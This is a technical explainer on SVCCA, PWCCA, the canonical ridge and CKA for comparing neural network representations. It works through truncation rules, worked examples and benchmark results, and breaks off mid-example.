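
Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the code that accompanied the work of Raghu, Morcos and their colleagues. Its main script computes CCA, and a tutorial includes an example implementation of SVCCA. Google archived the code in January 2023, but *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) still used it for its SVCCA experiments.

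### 99 percent of what?

The main text of the SVCCA paper describes keeping enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. The formula in its appendix keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99 percent of the total. These rules differ because variance is proportional to the square of a singular value. They would match if the terms the appendix calls singular values were eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

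The two rules can keep different numbers of directions. The variance rule reduces layer C from the first section, whose two neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 10, to a single direction. But the larger neuron accounts for only 10/11, or 91 percent, of the sum of the singular values, so the appendix rule keeps both directions.

The gap can be much wider in a larger layer. For a layer with 512 directions whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/512, the variance rule keeps 54 directions and the appendix rule keeps 479. The appendix rule never keeps fewer than the variance rule, because squaring gives the largest singular values a bigger share of the total. Comparing two such layers on 900 inputs under the appendix rule would leave 958 columns in total, more than the number of inputs, which forces some perfect correlations. Anyone reporting "SVCCA at 99 percent" should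 say which rule they used.

### What plain CCA cannot tell apart

Raghu and colleagues justify the SVD step with an example of three subspaces, A, B and C (not the small layers in the first section). A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 coincide with A and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 coincide with A, but its other 150 are useful directions that A lacks. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or C, so it does not distinguish B, where A captures everything of interest, from C, where A captures only part.

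If the noise in B is weak enough, the SVD cuts B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200 or slightly fewer. The number of directions kept then distinguishes B from C, but the SVCCA score does not. A is the narrower layer in both comparisons, so each score is the mean of 50 correlations that all equal 1, and both scores are 1.

Reducing the data first can change the score when both layers are wide. If two copies of B share the same 50 directions but have independent noise in the other 150, plain CCA with plentiful data gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 of 0, for a mean of 0.25. SVCCA removes the noise and gives a mean of 1. Two layers like C, which share 50 directions and each have 150 different useful ones, get 0.25 from both methods. The case of two wide layers matters for most comparisons between networks because the layers usually have similar widths.

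This works only if the noise is weak enough, because SVD separates noise from signal only by variance. If the 50 shared directions have a standard deviation of 1, the 99 percent rule removes all 150 noise directions only when their standard deviation is below about 0.058. At 0.1, the noise carries nearly 3 percent of the variance, so the rule removes 51 noise directions and keeps 99. The score for the two noisy layers is then 50/149, or 0.34, which is much closer to plain CCA's 0.25 than to 1.

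### Two layers that share one signal

A smaller example shows the effect of the cut-off. Let a, b, c and d be independent signals with variance one. Each layer has two neurons, with standard deviations of 100 and 1.

In one comparison the layers share their large direction:

X = (100a, b) and Y = (100a, d).

In the other they share the small one:

X = (100a, b) and Y = (100c, b).

Whitening rescales 100a to a, so CCA ignores the difference in size. Both comparisons have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues point out more generally that any measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to networks that match only in their large principal components and networks that match only in their small ones.

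The large neuron has 99.99 percent of the variance in its layer and 99.01 percent of the sum of singular values, so SVCCA keeps only that direction under either version of the rule. The score is therefore 1 when the layers share 100a. When they share b, SVCCA compares a with c, which are independent, so the score is 0.

Both answers are calculated correctly. The layers share one signal in each case, and whether it counts toward the similarity score depends on the truncation. Anyone who uses SVCCA assumes that variance is a good guide to importance.

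Some arguments support that assumption, such as Kornblith and colleagues' argument that gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. But a network may also use a signal that varies little, since the next layer can multiply b by 1,000 if b is useful. A neuron that outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.0001. Beside a hundred neurons of variance one, it would fall within the discarded 1 percent, even if it detects a rare road sign that the network must not miss. The 2016 paper on small samples makes a similar statistical objection, that PCA picks the components with the most variance within one data set, which may not be the ones that correlate across two. It proposes choosing the number of components together with the number of correlated signals, instead of fixing the PCA step in advance.

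### The invariance that truncation gives up

Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA, unlike plain CCA, is unchanged by an invertible linear transformation only if the retained subspace stays the same. Rotating the data doesn't affect SVCCA because each direction in the data keeps its variance, but stretching the data can change which directions are retained.

Suppose we divide the first neuron's activations in each layer of the example by 100 and multiply the next layer's corresponding weights by 100. The networks' outputs don't change. But the two neurons in each layer now have equal variance, so SVCCA keeps both, and its scores for the two comparisons change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each.

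Batch normalisation rescales each neuron or channel to a standard mean and variance. Because this is an invertible linear change plus a constant, CCA should score a layer's activations before and after normalisation as a perfect match. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, SVCCA scores for such pairs were slightly below perfect. They attribute this to the rescaling having changed the directions that make up 99 percent of the variance.

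Some researchers rescale the neurons before the SVD. In *To Align or Not to Align*, a study of encoders for images, sound and text, Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025) divide each feature by its standard deviation, then keep the top k singular vectors. The SVD then ranks a direction highly when many neurons share it, rather than because one neuron has high variance. This may well be a better guide to importance, but scores computed with and without this step are not comparable.

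### How current papers choose the cut-off

Recent studies keep either enough components to explain a set share of the variance or a fixed number of components. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which relates language models' internal connectivity to their reasoning performance, follows the original approach and gives 99 percent of the variance as an example. *The Geometry of Updates* calls 99 percent standard. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of whether models truly forget data that developers try to remove, also uses a variance threshold, but it reports SVCCA only as a supplement to linear CKA.

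Papers that keep a fixed number of components choose very different numbers. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, compare a vision-language model's final layer with and without an image, over about 2,000 words. They standardise each feature and keep 10 components, citing numerical stability and the amount of computation. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports SVCCA for pairs of language models with 64 components and again with 128. Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, reduce image and text representations to 50 components before CCA, because CCA works poorly on high-dimensional data. They say SVCCA replaces this kind of heuristic cut-off with one that depends on the data, such as 99 percent of the variance, but the SVCCA scores they report use 10 components.

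Keeping a fixed number of components gives every pair of layers the same number of columns, so the chance level stays the same across comparisons on the same number of inputs. However, the share of variance captured then varies from layer to layer. In the 512-direction layer above, 10 components capture 94.3% of the variance, 50 capture 98.9%, 64 capture 99.2% and 128 capture 99.6%. In a layer with a flatter spectrum, 10 components might capture very little. Keeping a fixed share of the variance instead can leave two layers of the same width with very different numbers of columns.

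The number of components kept directly affects the SVCCA score. If two layers share only their ten largest directions, then, ignoring chance correlations, SVCCA gives 1 with 10 components, 0.2 with 50, and 0.08 with 128. An SVCCA score therefore means little without its cut-off. Ideally, a study would report scores at several cut-offs, as *Ventriloquist LLMs* does.

How the correlations are summarized can make the cut-off matter even more. *Looking Inside LLMs* replaces the mean with a sum of ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) over the correlations ρ. This transformation is Fisher's z, and apart from the base of the logarithm, it gives the amount each correlation adds to Wyner's common information. Because the score is a sum, every additional direction with any correlation raises it, including directions that correlate only by chance.

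### Projection weighting

A PCA or SVD cut-off gives each direction either full weight or none. Morcos and colleagues instead kept the directions and weighted them, arguing that the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations will typically underestimate similarity because networks don't rely on the full dimensionality of their layers.

Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) starts with the ordinary canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length one, and let xⱼ be the activation vector of neuron j. The weight of direction i is

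αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + … + |hᵢ·x_p|,

and the score is the weighted mean

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

A direction gets a large weight if the layer's neurons have large components along it. Numerical errors can leave the computed canonical variables not quite perpendicular to each other, so Morcos and colleagues make them perpendicular again before computing the weights.

For X = (100a, b), the weights of a and b are in the ratio 100 to 1. PWCCA is therefore 100/101, or 0.99, when the layers share 100a, and 1/101, or 0.01, when they share b. These scores are close to SVCCA's, but PWCCA varies gradually with the neurons' scale. If the large neuron had a standard deviation of 3, SVCCA would keep both directions and give 0.5 in each case, whereas PWCCA would give 0.75 and 0.25.

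Morcos and colleagues compared the plain mean, SVCCA and PWCCA on simulated layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. In the first layer, k neurons carried a signal drawn from a normal distribution with variance one, and the other 200 − k carried weaker noise, with k ranging from 20 to 199. The second layer contained a random rotation of the same signal and fresh noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure, while PWCCA stayed largely stable. SVCCA performed between the two.

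SVCCA's rule of keeping 99 percent of the variance helps explain why it came second. Morcos and colleagues drew the noise from N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the standard deviation, then with 20 signal neurons the 180 noise neurons have about 8 percent of the variance, and SVCCA has to keep most of the noise directions to reach 99 percent. If 0.1 is the variance, it keeps even more. The test also favours any method that treats high variance as a sign of signal, because the signal was made stronger than the noise. Morcos and colleagues defend this choice by citing work showing that networks can lose their smallest weights without much harm, but that work is about weights, not the variance of activations.

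One drawback of PWCCA is that it takes its weights from only one layer, so it is not symmetric. If X = (100a, b) and Y = (a, 100d), the layers share a, which is large in X and small in Y. Weighting by X gives 0.99 and weighting by Y gives 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues made the measure symmetric by adding the two scores. They also note that rotating a layer can change PWCCA. If one neuron carries a direction with variance 2, the direction gets a weight proportional to 1.41, but if a rotation splits that variance equally between two neurons, the weight becomes proportional to 2.

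Replacing the absolute values in PWCCA's weights with squares, and squaring the correlations, removes the dependence on rotation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the result equals the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains. PWCCA is therefore closely related to measuring how well one layer predicts another.

Weighting the canonical correlations does not stabilise the whitening step or reduce the number of columns that CCA can combine. In at least some of their experiments, Morcos and colleagues used a threshold to remove low-variance directions before applying PWCCA. They also considered using Bartlett's test to estimate how many canonical correlations are statistically significant and averaging only those, but they left this for later work because the test takes a lot of computation.

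### The canonical ridge

Another option is the canonical ridge, which Hrishikesh Vinod proposed in 1976 and which changes the whitening step. It adds a constant κ to every neuron's variance, replacing the covariance matrices E and F with E + κI and F + κI, where I is the identity matrix. After whitening, a principal component with variance λ then has variance λ/(λ + κ) instead of the usual 1. This is close to 1 for components with variance far above κ and close to 0 for components with variance far below it. The constant also keeps the division stable, because whitening never divides by less than √κ.

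The singular values from the canonical ridge are no longer correlations. They shrink as κ grows, so even a layer compared with itself gets values below 1, and the score needs to be normalised. Kornblith and colleagues derive several ways to do this. One divides the sum of the squared singular values by the product of two terms, one for each layer, where each term is the square root of the sum of that layer's squared factors λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0 and layers of equal width, this gives the mean-square CCA score, which ignores variance. As κ grows without limit, it approaches linear CKA, which depends heavily on variance.

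Setting κ = 1 halves the variance of the small neuron in the example and hardly changes that of the large one. The score is 0.80 when the layers share the large direction and 0.20 when they share the small one.

| Score | Layers share 100a | Layers share b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Canonical ridge, κ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Kornblith and colleagues advise against the ridge for exploratory work. Researchers would have to choose κ, perhaps by testing each value on held-out data, which takes a lot of computation and gives estimates that depend on the sample size. A good κ makes the fitted map work better on new inputs, but they wanted to measure similarity, not build a map, and they thought the penalty made "similarity" more ambiguous. Some studies use a ridge only for stability. *The Geometry of Updates*, for example, adds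 one to the covariances after the SVD has removed the smallest directions.

### A shortcut for convolutional layers

In comparisons between different convolutional layers, the layer described earlier, with 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid, has 290,400 columns, so its covariance matrix would have about 84 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues avoid computing most of them by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites a grid of activations as a sum of wave patterns. The transform acts as a rotation (with complex numbers), so it does not change the canonical correlations.

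If the data set contains every shifted version of each image, and the network treats the edges of an image as if they wrapped around, different wave patterns are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix then splits into 3,025 blocks of 96 by 96, with about 28 million entries in total, and a computer can process the blocks in parallel. Real data sets do not contain every shift, but Raghu and colleagues found that the covariance of one channel of a network trained on ImageNet was still approximately diagonal after the transform without the added shifts. The shortcut is therefore exact under their assumptions and a reasonable approximation outside them.

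## What the scores showed in trained networks, and the layer-matching test

Most of the early findings from SVCCA and PWCCA come from small networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Raghu and colleagues used a convolutional network with four convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, and a deeper residual network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

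### How many directions a layer needs

Raghu and colleagues trained the convolutional network twice, from different random starts, and used SVCCA to compare the two copies of each layer. They then kept only the best-matched directions of a layer's output and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for their high activation, they needed far more than 25 to match that accuracy.

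This evidence rests on the network's accuracy, so it doesn't depend on how we interpret a similarity score. Its main weakness is that the baseline was single neurons. Leading principal components would have been a stronger baseline, and without them we can't tell how much the CCA step added to the SVD step. A small number of directions is also less surprising near the output of a ten-class classifier. The output layer computes ten weighted sums, so it responds to at most ten directions of the layer that feeds it.

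The useful directions were spread across neurons rather than aligned with single ones. Raghu and colleagues took the top 20 directions of one layer and then allowed the network to use only the 100 neurons that contributed most to them. Accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions alone, so each direction must draw on more than five neurons on average.

If a layer needs only k directions, we can shrink it. Let P be the matrix that projects the layer's output x onto those directions. The next layer normally computes Wx, and Raghu and colleagues replaced this with (WPᵀ)(Px), which passes only k numbers between the layers. With 512 neurons on each side and k = 25, two thin matrices with 25,600 weights in total replace one with 262,144. In practice they compressed less than this, reducing the last five layers before the output to 0.35 of their original size, one after another, and accuracy hardly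 changed. The directions that worked best came from comparing a layer with the network's own outputs rather than with a second network.

### Layers near the input settle first

Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the fully trained network. Layers near the input reached their final representations first and higher layers followed, except for the very top layers. They saw this pattern in both CIFAR-10 networks and in an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time.

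Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with PWCCA on LSTM language models and again found that lower layers settled first. In a deeper model, the result changed noticeably when they replaced PWCCA's weighted mean of the canonical correlations with a plain mean, so the choice of summary matters. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which involve no fitting, also showed the lower layers settling first, though with more noise, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of CCA.

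The finding suggested a way to train with less computation, called freeze training. Each layer's weights stop changing at a set point, starting with the layer nearest the input. Raghu and colleagues froze each layer of the convolutional network at a fraction of training equal to its position divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 10 would stop after 30 percent of training. On a ten-layer network, this schedule skips 45 percent of all layer updates. For the residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way. Averaged over ten runs, freeze training reduced computation and improved accuracy on new images. They likened the accuracy gain to the effect of stopping training early.

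Freeze training is a fair practical test of the claim that lower layers settle early, but not a strict one. SVCCA ignores most linear transformations of a layer's activations, so a layer could reach a high score while its activations were still rotating. Freezing it then may do no harm simply because the layers above are still learning and can adapt to the frozen layer's activations.

### Classes, starts and architectures

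Raghu and colleagues also asked where in a network information about a class appears. They compared each layer of a residual network trained on ImageNet with the logit of a class, the network's raw score for that class before it is converted to a probability. Because a logit is a single column, CCA gives only one correlation, between the logit and the weighted sum of the layer's activations most correlated with it. A high correlation means that a linear readout of that layer already predicts the network's final score for the class.

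The five classes compared were firetruck, two breeds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. The score for firetruck rose much earlier in the network than the scores for the dogs. The curves for the two terriers were nearly the same, as were those for the husky and the Eskimo dog. This is plausible, since telling similar breeds apart takes finer detail than recognising a firetruck, but five hand-picked classes are a small sample.

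Two convolutional networks trained from different random starts were similar in their first and last layers and less similar in the middle. The convolutional and the residual network were similar in their lower layers and less so higher up. A reader in 2017 would have concluded that networks of the same design learn rather different things in their middle layers.

### Labels, width and learning rate

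Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA distance, which is one minus the PWCCA score, to compare groups of networks that differ in a known way. They first trained two groups of five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One group learned the true labels, and the other learned shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising the training images. The shuffle was the same for all five networks. All the networks reached almost zero training error.

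In the early layers, the distances between networks were about the same in all the comparisons, perhaps because any image network needs edge detectors. In the later layers, the networks with true labels were clearly closer to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were as far from one another as from the networks with true labels, even though all five had memorised the same wrong answers. At the output, the networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but only those with true labels agreed on the test images.

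Cosine and Euclidean distance did not show this difference. Plain CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern, but plain CCA missed the increase in similarity among the true-label networks over the last two layers. Morcos and colleagues also say that both methods overestimate the distance in early layers. They had no independent measure of the true distance, so this criticism depends on PWCCA being right.

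Morcos and colleagues then trained thirteen groups of five networks, with widths from a quarter of the default number of filters per layer to seven times that number. Wider networks were more alike. Because width itself might affect the score, they compared a random 128 filters from the final layer of each network. As width increased, the distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, while the distance between trained ones fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, so most of the effect comes from learning. Kornblith and colleagues later found the same trend with CKA, and found that early layers stop becoming more similar at smaller widths than later ones.

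Across these networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues computed the distance from training images alone, so they suggested that it might predict test accuracy without a validation set. The experiment is not enough to support this, because wider networks were both more accurate and more alike. Width could produce the correlation even if similarity were unrelated to accuracy among networks of the same width. A correlation within each width would be more convincing.

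The largest experiment used 200 networks with the same design but different random initialisations and learning rates. The networks formed five clusters based on the distances between their eighth layers, with one cluster far from the other four. The clusters corresponded to the learning rates, even though all the networks had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy. Morcos and other co-authors had earlier grouped the same networks by comparing how well each one withstood the deletion of its filters with how well it generalised. The two groupings agreed almost perfectly. This is the paper's best support for PWCCA, because the deletion method doesn't use CCA.

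### The layer-matching test

None of these experiments checked SVCCA or PWCCA against a known answer for trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check using two networks with the same architecture and different random starts. For each layer in one network, the layer with the highest similarity score in the other should be the one at the same depth.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers, and compared every pair. The test excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidate matches for each layer, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. It used the training images because CCA needs many inputs, and it ran SVCCA with the recommended 99 percent threshold. For PWCCA and linear regression, which are not symmetric, it added the scores from both directions.

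Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to translate English into German. Each encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Each sublayer performs four operations, and the researchers recorded the activations after each one. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly.

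| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
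| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly. The measures based on CCA performed near the level of guessing, except mean CCA, which was well below it and so systematically gave higher scores to the wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried other SVCCA thresholds, but none revealed the order of the layers. The normalisation in CKA, which divides by how strongly each layer resembles itself, was essential. Without it, the same quantity matched only 22.2 percent of layers correctly. Unlike the other measures, CKA also found sensible correspondences between networks with different architectures.

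The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every measure did far better than guessing, and mean-square CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives most weight to inputs that lie close together, was more consistent than linear CKA, at 89 to 98 percent, but only with a suitable kernel width. A narrower kernel scored 70.5 to 76.5 percent on the Transformers and 80.6 percent on the convolutional networks.

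Layer size is a likely reason for the contrast. The first layers of the convolutional network produce 16,384 activations per image and the last pooling layer produces 64, whereas all the Transformer's sublayers have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues also compared the Transformers on 75,804 words and word fragments. CCA finds more correlation when a layer has more columns, so in the convolutional network a wide layer could outscore the correct one. This explanation is an inference, because the two experiments also differ in architecture and task, and Kornblith and colleagues did not isolate the effect of layer size.

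CCA does miss one pattern in the Transformer. One of the four operations multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor. After this step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resembled each other and feed-forward sublayers resembled each other. CCA could not show this pattern because rescaling individual neurons leaves its scores unchanged, which is why both CCA rows in the table have identical figures before and after scaling. The pattern appeared consistently in all the networks, so the scale of the neurons was part of what the networks had learned.

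### What the test takes for granted

The layer-matching test assumes that a layer's correct match in another network is the layer at the same depth. This doesn't always hold, though it seems reasonable for an ordinary network, where the two layers have the same position, size and training data. Kornblith and colleagues trained a convolutional network eight times as deep as their base design and found, with CKA, that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of simple classifiers fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. When neighbouring layers do almost the same thing, even a good measure may not match a layer to its counterpart, and low accuracy on the test would be the correct result.

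Passing the test is also weaker evidence for a measure than it sounds. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so a measure passes if the counterpart layer scores 0.51 and every other layer scores 0.50. A measure could also pass without checking that the layers represent the inputs in the same way. For example, it could compare only how variance is distributed over the principal components and ignore which inputs produce which activations. Two networks of the same design may well have similar distributions at the same depth, so this measure could match many layers correctly.

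A more basic objection is that two networks with different random starts may really learn different things, in which case the test penalises a measure for correctly detecting the difference.

### Testing measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tried to settle such questions by testing whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore changes that don't. They compared linear CKA, PWCCA and orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. They also tested two plain CCA scores, which did much worse than PWCCA.

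One version of the layer-matching test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random start. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. According to CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers three steps away in the same model. With Procrustes distance, this was true only once the gap reached four or five layers.

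CKA did poorly in their next test. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a simple classifier, or probe, could predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They called a change detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between two models with different random starts. The probe reached 80 percent accuracy on the intact layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

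| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA depends mostly on the largest components, so it barely changed when the others were lost, even after much of the sentiment information had gone. PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three, even though it had the highest threshold to exceed, set by the distance between random starts.

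To make the comparison systematic, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations and used the most accurate one in each set, on some task, as the reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy. A good measure puts the representations that behave most differently furthest from the reference. The rank correlations for language models are below, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

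| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Random start and layer depth | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning start | Accuracy on sentences built to defeat word-matching | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
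| Pre-training and fine-tuning start | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning start | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

PWCCA was the weakest measure when depth varied and the strongest when components were missing. None of the measures worked on the hardest tasks. Procrustes distance was close to the best on most rows, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures.

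The fourth row matters most for the layer-matching test. Its 100 models started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the randomness of their fine-tuning. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on trickier sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. PWCCA ranked these models better than CKA did, although it was computed only on ordinary sentences, and the difference was statistically significant for most layers. Some of the sensitivity to random starts that makes CCA-type measures fail the layer-matching test therefore reflects real differences in behaviour. Ding and colleagues concluded that their first test, which counted all such sensitivity as a fault, needed refinement.

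The study does not cover SVCCA. It also has no PWCCA results for image networks, because the layers had more neurons than there were test images.

### Where CCA-type measures stand now

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models that differ only in their random start. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with different numbers of random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get further apart.

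No measure did best everywhere. Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. A measure that compares which inputs are nearest neighbours did best on images. As a group, the CCA-type measures did worse than measures that align neurons or rotate representations, those that compare similarities between inputs, and those that compare neighbours, though individual results varied and some were good. The scores below are for one model in each field on two of the tests, where 1 is the best possible score.

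| Measure | Random labels: graph | Text | Image | Layer distance: graph | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

SVCCA was at least as good as CKA at distinguishing models trained on true labels from models trained on random labels. PWCCA perfectly ordered the layers of BERT, a text model whose layers all have the same width, but failed on ResNet18, an image model whose layers vary in width. Kornblith and colleagues found the same split between Transformers and convolutional networks, which strengthens the case that unequal layer sizes cause much of the failure.

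Klabunde and colleagues caution that the layer-matching test is only as reliable as its assumption about which representations should match. They say the same of several of their own tests, because they cannot fully control what a model learns.

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity measures separate families of models. They grouped 35 image models trained on ImageNet by architecture and by whether their training used labels. For each measure they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores, so a higher d′ means the measure separates the families more clearly.

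| Measure | What it allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Compares distances between inputs, with no fitting | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares similarities between inputs, with no fitting | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up neurons | 3.59 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotates one representation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Applies any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Applies linear maps to both sides | 1.55 |
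| SVCCA | Applies linear maps to both sides, after compression | 1.02 |

The more freedom a measure has to transform the representations, the worse it separates the families. This need not be a defect, because families that encode the same information in different coordinates should score as similar on a measure designed to ignore coordinates. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low values reflect a real convergence between models or a limitation of the measures. They also compared brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs, but left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the large number of measurement points relative to photographs inflated the scores.

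Recent work mostly treats CCA-type measures as predecessors of CKA. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, describe CCA-type measures as foundational and accept Kornblith and colleagues' view that a measure should not ignore arbitrary linear changes. They also argue that existing measures, including CKA, have no consistent threshold for a good score. Their alternative measures how often two representations agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C, which is about half the time for unrelated representations of any size. CKA won the layer-matching test, but *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that it too can report spurious similarity when there are many neurons and few inputs, and that recording only some of a layer's neurons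 distorts both CKA and SVCCA.

SVCCA is still used, including for large language models, as in *Looking Inside LLMs*. *Erased, but Not Gone* describes it as largely superseded for comparing networks with different random initializations. In its experiments, SVCCA and CKA gave similar profiles across the layers. But models that had supposedly forgotten some of their training data looked more similar to a model that had never seen that data when measured with SVCCA than with CKA, so a researcher relying on SVCCA alone would have judged the forgetting more complete.

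## Best-case alignment and inherent alignment

CCA-type measures and CKA often give different results about which networks are alike, partly because they measure different kinds of agreement. Yoon and colleagues describe the difference in an appendix that classifies similarity measures. CCA and SVCCA fit linear projections that bring one representation closer to the other, so they measure the "best-case alignment achievable through adaptation". CKA compares the representations as they are, so it measures what Yoon and colleagues call inherent similarity. They label the two groups "data-driven" and "canonical", but "fitted" and "fixed" are clearer names because canonical correlation analysis belongs to the data-driven group.

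Their other fixed measure is a local version of CKA called CKNNA. It counts a pair of inputs only if the second is among the k nearest neighbours of the first in both representations. When k is large enough to cover every input, CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA.

"Adaptation" here means choosing the weights a and b in the sums Xa and Yb. The networks themselves don't change, since Yoon and colleagues froze their models and recorded the activations before fitting the weights. Neither network ever uses the sums, so a high CCA score doesn't show that one network could use the other's activations directly.

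### The argument from the maximum

CCA finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each layer's neurons, that correlates most. A single neuron is itself one of these sums, so the largest canonical correlation is at least as high as the correlation between any neuron of one layer and any neuron of the other. A high value shows that some pair of weighted sums correlates strongly, but not that the original layers had similar distances between inputs or the same nearest neighbours.

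Two invented layers illustrate this. Layer C is from the first section, and layer D has the same two signals with their sizes swapped.

| Input | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −10 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −10 | −10 | −1 |

Input 1 is 2 units from input 3 and 20 from input 2 in C, but 20 from input 3 and 2 from input 2 in D. Every input has a different nearest neighbour in the two layers, but both canonical correlations are 1 because D1 is ten times C1 and D2 is a tenth of C2.

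The argument holds for the largest correlation, but most published scores are means. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that if we whiten two layers of equal width and rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible, the resulting agreement is the mean canonical correlation. The mean is therefore also a maximum, since no other complete set of uncorrelated sums has a higher average correlation. But because the set must be complete, the average includes the weak directions as well as the strong ones.

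As a result, the mean can be lower than the agreement that was there before any fitting. Suppose that s, u and v are independent signals with variance one, and that

X = (s + 0.1u, s − 0.1u) and Y = (s + 0.1v, s − 0.1v).

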